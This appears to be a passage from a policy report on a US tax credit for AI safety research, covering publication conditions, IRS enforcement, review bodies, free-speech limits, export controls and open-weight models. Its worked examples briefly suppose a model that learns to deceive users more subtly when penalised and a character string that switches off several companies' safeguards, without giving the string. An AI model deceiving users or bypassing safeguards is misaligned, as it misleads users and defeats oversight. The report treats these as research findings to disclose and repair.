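The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives officials more information. Developers that sign this voluntary code send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and model reports, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the developers' safeguards. Officials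 can compare a summary with the original, but the code doesn't require them to approve it, and the public can't tell whether they have compared the two.

Independent auditors could do some of this checking. Illinois passed a bill in 2026 that would require annual outside audits of advanced models. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, licensed organisations would audit developers' compliance with federal transparency rules, though the draft's definition of an audit doesn't mention redactions. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that by December Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might proceed without Obernolte.

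A publication condition could require both a public explanation, as in California, and a full copy for officials, as in Europe. An expert body would hold the complete paper, and readers of the public version would know what was missing, though someone would still have to read both versions.

### Four cases

The table shows how these choices could apply to four findings. The time limits are judgments, since no known study shows how long a developer should be allowed to wait.

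| Finding | What everyone can read | What goes to restricted recipients | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed alignment method | The method, tests and results, with code if it exists | Nothing | Within 3 months of the project ending |
| Unpatched weakness in several models | A warning, then the full attack | The attack, to affected developers and a government institute | Private notice within 7 days, warning within 30, attack after repairs |
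| Private test set | The purpose, scoring method, overall results and a few sample questions | The full test, to a government institute and vetted evaluators | Paper within 6 months; questions after 2 years or when replaced |
| Interpretability tool in proprietary code | A complete description and a separate version that works on a public model | Access to the original tool, to a few replicators | Within 6 months, or sooner once a patent application is filed |

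**Failed alignment method.** Suppose a developer tries to stop its model from deceiving users by penalising deceptive answers, but the model only learns to deceive them less obviously. The developer might prefer to keep this result private because it would save rivals money. But publishing it would give away no working product, so the disclosure loss should be small. A three-month deadline is short enough for the report to reach other developers before many of them repeat the work. If the experiment revealed a danger in a model that people were already using, the developer should warn them at once rather than wait for the report.

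Suppose a developer finds that the same string of characters switches off the safeguards of its own models and those of five other companies. It should tell the other five within a week, including any that don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A public warning, without the string, would follow within 30 days. The attack itself could become public once the developers had repaired their models.

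If the flaw remained unrepaired, outside reviewers could reconsider the restriction every six months and release the details once most serious attackers probably knew them. The developer should be able to collect its credit in the meantime if it met the earlier deadlines. Otherwise, it would lose money by waiting and have a reason to publish too early.

Suppose a developer writes a private test set of 2,000 questions to find out whether a model lies under pressure. Publishing them all would spoil the test, but if the developer kept them all secret, nobody else could check its claim that its own model passed. A government institute could hold the questions and use them to test every company's models, including the developer's. The developer would still have an advantage, because it could train its models on its own test. The institute could reduce this advantage by adding questions the developer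 hadn't seen.

The developer would publish the test questions after two years, when it would probably need a new test anyway. Questions about making weapons should stay private for longer, because answering them could be dangerous even after the test is out of date.

Suppose an interpretability tool can detect when a model is about to give an answer that it has internally marked as false, but the tool's code depends on the developer's private training system. Releasing all of the code would expose secrets unrelated to interpretability. Publishing a full description instead would better protect those secrets, but other researchers might take months to rebuild the tool. The developer could instead write a small separate version for a model that anyone can download. Congress could count the cost of writing this version as qualifying spending, since the developer might have no other use for it.

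The separate version would show that the method works on the public model, but the method might work less well on the developer's own model. A few replicators could test the original tool on the developer's computers, without copying any code, and publish how often it gave a false alarm or missed a lie. The developer shouldn't be able to veto their report, but it could have 30 days to point out any trade secrets included by mistake.

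## Requirement or bonus, and how a tax authority would enforce it

Once Congress has defined an adequate publication, it has to decide whether a developer that doesn't produce one loses all of the credit, part of it or none. Someone then has to check, perhaps years after the developer claimed the credit, whether the paper exists and whether it leaves out the useful part.

### Three rules and three projects

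This example again uses the interpretability method, the classifier design and the training recipe. Each costs $10 million, and publishing them would cost the developer $0, $2 million and $8 million respectively. The example assumes that the developer will do all three projects under any rule, and it leaves out compliance costs. Congress could offer a 25% credit with no condition, a 25% credit that the developer loses if it doesn't publish, or a 15% credit with a 10-point dissemination bonus similar to the European one.

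| | 25%, no condition | 25%, lost without publication | 15%, plus 10 points for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability method | $2.5m, secret or published | $2.5m, published | $2.5m, published |
| Classifier design | $2.5m, secret | $2.5m, published | $1.5m, secret |
| Training recipe | $2.5m, secret | No credit, secret | $1.5m, secret |
| Projects supported | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Projects published | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 |
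| **Cost to the Treasury** | **$7.5m** | **$5.0m** | **$5.5m** |

The requirement produces the most papers at the lowest cost. All $2.5 million of the classifier's credit depends on publication, enough to cover the $2 million loss. Under the bonus, only $1 million depends on publication, so the developer takes the basic $1.5 million and keeps the classifier secret. If the developer would have published the interpretability method anyway, the bonus produces no extra papers, and the Treasury could save $1 million by paying a flat 15%.

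A credit with no publication condition makes sense if the government mainly wants more safety research and doesn't mind whether others can read it. A requirement limits public money to research whose results other people can use. A bonus supports every kind of safety research and also gets developers to publish when they would lose little by doing so.

The ranking changes if the developer needs $1.2 million of help to start each project. Under the requirement, it would then need $3.2 million for the classifier project, because it would also have to cover the $2 million disclosure loss. Only the interpretability project would go ahead, costing the Treasury $2.5 million. The bonus would get all three projects done for $5.5 million and still produce one paper. So a requirement works better than a bonus if developers would do the research anyway, but not if the research depends on the credit.

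Evidence on ordinary research, which companies can keep secret, gives some support to a basic rate that doesn't require publication. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the average research credit should rise from 8.2% to 14% if research returns twice as much to society as to the company, and to 21% if it returns four times as much. If developers could claim both the ordinary credit and the safety credit on the same spending, a basic rate of about 6% to 13% would make up the difference. These estimates are for research in general, though, not safety research.

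If developers can claim only one of the two credits for each dollar they spend, a publication requirement works as a bonus, because developers who don't publish can still claim the ordinary credit. Publishing to get the 25% safety credit then gains them only 16.8 points. Letting developers claim both credits would restore the full 25-point incentive but cost the Treasury more.

Congress could also divide the 25% differently. With a 4% basic rate and a 21-point bonus, the developer would publish both the interpretability method and the classifier and get $0.4 million for the training recipe. The Treasury would pay $5.4 million in total. Keeping the basic rate at 15% and adding a 21-point bonus would produce the same two papers but cost the Treasury $8.7 million.

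### From the claim to the paper

A company claims a tax credit for the year it spends the money, but the results may come much later. Suppose a developer spends money on a project in 2028 and files its tax return in October 2029. The IRS normally has three years to correct a return, so it has until October 2032. If the project ends in June 2032 and the developer has six months to publish, the paper isn't due until December, which is too late for the IRS to take back the credit if the developer doesn't publish.

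The tax credit for restoring historic buildings has a similar problem, because the owner may finish the work and claim the credit before the National Park Service certifies that the work suits the building's historic character. According to the IRS's *Rehabilitation Credit*, the owner can claim it provisionally by attaching the application for certification to the tax return. An owner who still has no certificate 30 months after filing must tell the IRS in writing, and the IRS then asks the owner to agree to a longer period for correcting the return. An owner who never gets the certificate should file an amended return without the credit.

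A safety credit could work the same way, with a published paper in place of the restored building. But it would be better if the longer period did not depend on the developer's agreement. Congress has made the extension automatic for taxpayers who postpone tax on insurance money for destroyed property because they intend to replace it. After the taxpayer reports whether it replaced the property, the IRS has three years to assess any tax due.

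Congress could also leave the old return unchanged and add the $2.5 million to the developer's tax bill for the year it missed the deadline. The tax code already requires this when a company claims an investment credit and sells the property too soon.

The law also needs a fixed final deadline, since a developer could otherwise avoid publishing by never declaring the project finished. It could require a report six months after the project ends or four years after the developer claims the credit, whichever comes first. A developer whose project was still running would report what it had found so far.

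Recapture should include interest. Without it, a developer that never meant to publish could claim $2.5 million, keep it for four years and pay back the same amount. At an interest rate of 5%, the interest-free loan would be worth about $540,000.

Even if recapture includes interest, a developer can see its results before deciding whether to publish. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of producing something that costs $0.5 million to disclose and a 20% chance of producing a secret worth $8 million. If the developer had to publish either way, it would lose an average of $2 million from disclosure and expect to gain $0.5 million after counting the credit. If it can repay the credit and keep the valuable secret, it expects to gain $1.6 million. This makes it more likely to take part, but the public misses the result other developers would most like to read.

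A bonus avoids many of these difficulties. The developer would claim 15% with its return for 2028 and keep it whether or not it published. It would claim the other 10 points in the year its paper came out. The IRS would have to recover money only if the paper turned out inadequate. Congress could instead hold back the whole 25% until publication, but $2.5 million in four years is worth only about $2.1 million today at 5% interest, and a company short of cash might not be able to wait.

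Recapture may also fail if the developer has gone bankrupt or has sold the credit, which Haykel's suggestion of a transferable credit would allow. Under the rules for transferable clean-energy investment credits, the buyer usually has to repay the government if the credit is recaptured. Buyers would probably pay much less for a credit they might have to repay because the developer didn't write a good paper.

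### A public register

Outsiders could help the IRS by reporting missing papers, but they would have to know which developers had claimed the credit, and tax returns are confidential. Congress has made an exception for the section 48C credit, under which companies apply for shares of a fixed sum to build clean-energy factories and similar projects. The IRS announced $6 billion of these awards in January 2025. The law requires the government to publish the name of each organisation with a certified project and the amount of its credit, according to the Department of Energy's *Applicant Self-Disclosed 48C Projects*. IRS lawyers recommended publishing these details only after the agency had sent the certification letter.

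Some companies choose to reveal their awards sooner. The Department of Energy lists them, and the list doesn't count as federal tax information because the companies volunteered the details outside the tax programme. A safety credit could use the same approach. A developer would register each project with a technical agency, which would publish the entry. The developer would then put the registration number on its tax return, and the IRS wouldn't have to disclose anything from it.

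Each entry could show the developer's name, its research question, the paper's due date, a link to the paper once it appeared, and whether the developer had withheld anything. Journalists and researchers could then count the overdue papers, as they do for clinical trials.

A detailed public entry might reveal too much at the start. If a developer registered a project on "detecting deception from a model's internal activity", its rivals would learn what it was researching. The public entry could name only a broad subject, such as interpretability, until the paper was due, while the agency would have the full plan from the beginning.

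A register can show that a paper is missing, but it can't show that a paper is inadequate.

### Who would judge the paper

*Supporting a Public Purpose in Research & Development* (Taylor, 2021) describes research tax credits as largely self-reported, with little oversight. It proposes an additional credit for research staff, with agencies that already fund research deciding what kinds of work qualify. A tax authority would need at least that much outside help to administer a safety credit.

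The IRS already relies on other agencies when a tax benefit depends on technical questions. The orphan-drug credit is worth 25% of a company's spending on clinical testing, according to Counsel Stack's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*. An IRS ruling for one drug company says the testing must take place after the drug is designated an orphan drug and before it is approved. The Food and Drug Administration makes both decisions, so it settles whether the drug is for a rare disease before the credited work begins, and the IRS checks the spending afterwards.

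A technical agency could decide in advance whether a project was safety research in much the same way. But the orphan-drug credit doesn't depend on what the company publishes, so it isn't a model for judging the results. The credit for historic buildings comes closer, since the National Park Service reviews the finished work as well as the building. Reviewing research would be harder in one respect, because a reviewer can't see an experiment left out of a paper, whereas an official can see that an owner has torn out an old staircase.

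Outside experts could take part, as they do under *§ 48C* of the Internal Revenue Code, which requires the Treasury to consult the Secretary of Energy when it awards certifications. The applications are confidential tax information, but the Department of Energy can show them to its staff and contractors, who advise the IRS on whether projects meet the technical criteria (Department of Energy, 2024). The department also recruits merit reviewers and asks them for a CV and an account of their expertise (Department of Energy, *Section 48 Tax Credit Program Merit Reviewer Registration Privacy Act Statement*, 2024).

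The obvious agency for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests advanced models. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to give it a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House had not voted on the bill by mid-September. Developers let the Center test their models voluntarily, and they might become less willing if it could also cost them millions of dollars in tax credits.

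Private reviewers are another possibility. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers submit to review by independent verification organisations. The same organisations could also review research papers. But if developers chose and paid their own reviewers, the reviewers would have a reason to be lenient. And many of the people best able to judge a safety paper work for the author's competitors, who shouldn't see the trade secrets in it.

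The work could be divided like this:

| Question | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Is this safety research? | Technical agency | Before the project starts |
| Did the developer spend the money? | IRS | After the claim |
| Does the paper contain substantially all the useful results? | Outside reviewers with no stake in the developer or its rivals | After publication, for a sample of papers |
| Is the withheld material dangerous? | Technical agency, with security-cleared experts | Before the developer can keep the credit, for every claim |
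| Must the developer repay the credit? | IRS, with an appeal to the courts | After an adverse finding |

Checking a sample may be enough for ordinary papers. In the earlier example of a method for reducing false claims, the developer could save $0.7 million by publishing a summary instead of a full paper. If it had to repay a $2.5 million credit when caught, it would lose money on average by cheating if reviewers caught more than 28% of such cases. If it also had to pay a fine equal to the credit, that threshold would fall to 14%.

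False claims of danger are harder to deter. A developer that falsely called its training recipe hazardous would gain the whole $2.5 million. If reviewers caught a quarter of such claims, the fine would have to exceed $7.5 million, on top of repayment, to make cheating unprofitable.

The usual tax penalties are much smaller, at 20% of the unpaid tax for carelessness and 75% for fraud. Even with the 75% penalty, reviewers would have to catch more than 57% of false claims to make them unprofitable, and fraud is difficult to prove when experts disagree about what is dangerous. The technical agency should therefore examine every hazard claim before the developer can keep the credit. That would be slow and expensive if there were many claims, which is another reason to define the exemption narrowly.

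### Conditions on speech

A developer might object that a publication condition forces it to speak, which the First Amendment generally forbids. Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that courts would uphold the condition if Congress limited it to the research that earns the credit.

In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), a nonprofit that planned to spend much of its effort on lobbying wanted its donors to be able to deduct their gifts. The US Supreme Court treated tax exemptions and deductions as subsidies, and held that Congress could decline to subsidise lobbying. The nonprofit could still lobby with other money. By the same reasoning, Congress can decline to subsidise secret research, because a developer that wants secrecy can pay for the research itself.

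But the government can't attach whatever conditions it likes. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court considered a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down that requirement by six votes to two. Congress can set conditions that define what its money is for, but it can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The requirement did that, and it also made the groups profess the government's belief as their own.

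A duty to report what a credited project found looks much more like a condition that defines the programme, because the developer describes its own results in its own words and doesn't have to endorse anyone else's view. The condition would be harder to defend if claiming the credit for one project obliged the developer to publish all its safety research, including work it had funded without the credit.

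Americans for Responsible Innovation would also require a developer's public safety framework to contain "ethical development commitments" and strategies for reducing bias. This requirement may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge. It would cover the company's conduct in general, not just the credited research. The requirement might survive if officials only checked that the developer had written some commitments, but it would begin to resemble the policy that the Court struck down in 2013 if they decided which ethical views were acceptable.

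The Court said in *Regan* that the case would have been different if Congress had used subsidies to suppress ideas. Reviewers should therefore check whether a paper is complete, without judging its conclusions. A developer that found a government safety test useless should get the same credit as one that praised it.

### Export controls

American export rules can apply to technical information as well as goods. Sending controlled information abroad, or showing it to a foreign researcher in the United States, may require a licence. But the Commerce Department's main regulations generally don't cover information that anyone can read without restriction, so full publication raises fewer problems under these rules than restricted sharing does.

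Suppose a developer wants to share an unpublished attack on AI models with vetted researchers at universities in California and Canada. Its lawyers would first have to find out whether the attack counted as controlled technology and which country each researcher came from. Many exchanges would need no licence, but the checks could take longer than the week in which a developer should warn others about a serious flaw. Congress could reduce the delay by having the Commerce Department approve the restricted channel in advance.

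A developer also can't lawfully publish classified results, and export law may require it to get the government's approval before publishing technical data about weapons. The tax law should let such a developer keep its credit if it files the full report with an agency that can lawfully hold it. Otherwise the developer would lose money by obeying the law.

Export rules for models themselves have changed quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. The rule exempted published weights. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. A publication condition should refer to whatever export law is in force, so that Congress doesn't have to amend the tax code after each change.

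*Position* (2025) proposes making AI companies more open by requiring leading developers to release small versions of their most advanced models after a delay, which would allow time to deal with security concerns. Enforcement would be tied partly to the Export Control Reform Act. The rule would apply to all leading developers, so none could avoid it by turning down a subsidy.

### Trading an antitrust exemption for open models

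The government could also reward openness with something other than money. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose an antitrust exemption in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. It would let the leading American AI companies cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Any company that used the exemption would have to release, on a predictable schedule, capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

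Their main concern is competition with China. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies release open models only occasionally, so other businesses can't plan around them.

This trade resembles a publication condition, since a company has to open something to receive a benefit, but it would open models rather than research findings. Outsiders could experiment on a model, which they often can't do when a developer publishes only a paper. They wouldn't learn from it how the developer made the model safe, or which methods failed.

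Compliance would be easier to check, because anyone could see whether a company had released a model on time, download it and measure its abilities. The government would still need to define "capable", or a company could meet the schedule by releasing a model of little use.

But mistakes would be harder to correct. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't withdraw access or update the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Companies that sell access to closed models benefit when the government is wary of open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say greater scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. A published research paper is just as hard to withdraw, but a developer can remove dangerous passages before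 publishing it. It is much harder to remove a dangerous ability from a model and be sure that no one can restore it.

The trade would cost the Treasury nothing directly, but it would harm the public if the companies used their protection to limit competition. It would also be a cruder incentive than a tax credit, because a company either has antitrust protection or doesn't, while Congress can raise a credit from 25% to 30% or pay more for some projects than for others.

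Its value to the companies is also uncertain. Just Security reports that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security, and that small start-ups have even fewer resources for legal review. Such companies would value protection highly. But OpenAI and its rivals have already begun safety talks without it, and a company that can already cooperate has little reason to give away a valuable model in exchange for it.
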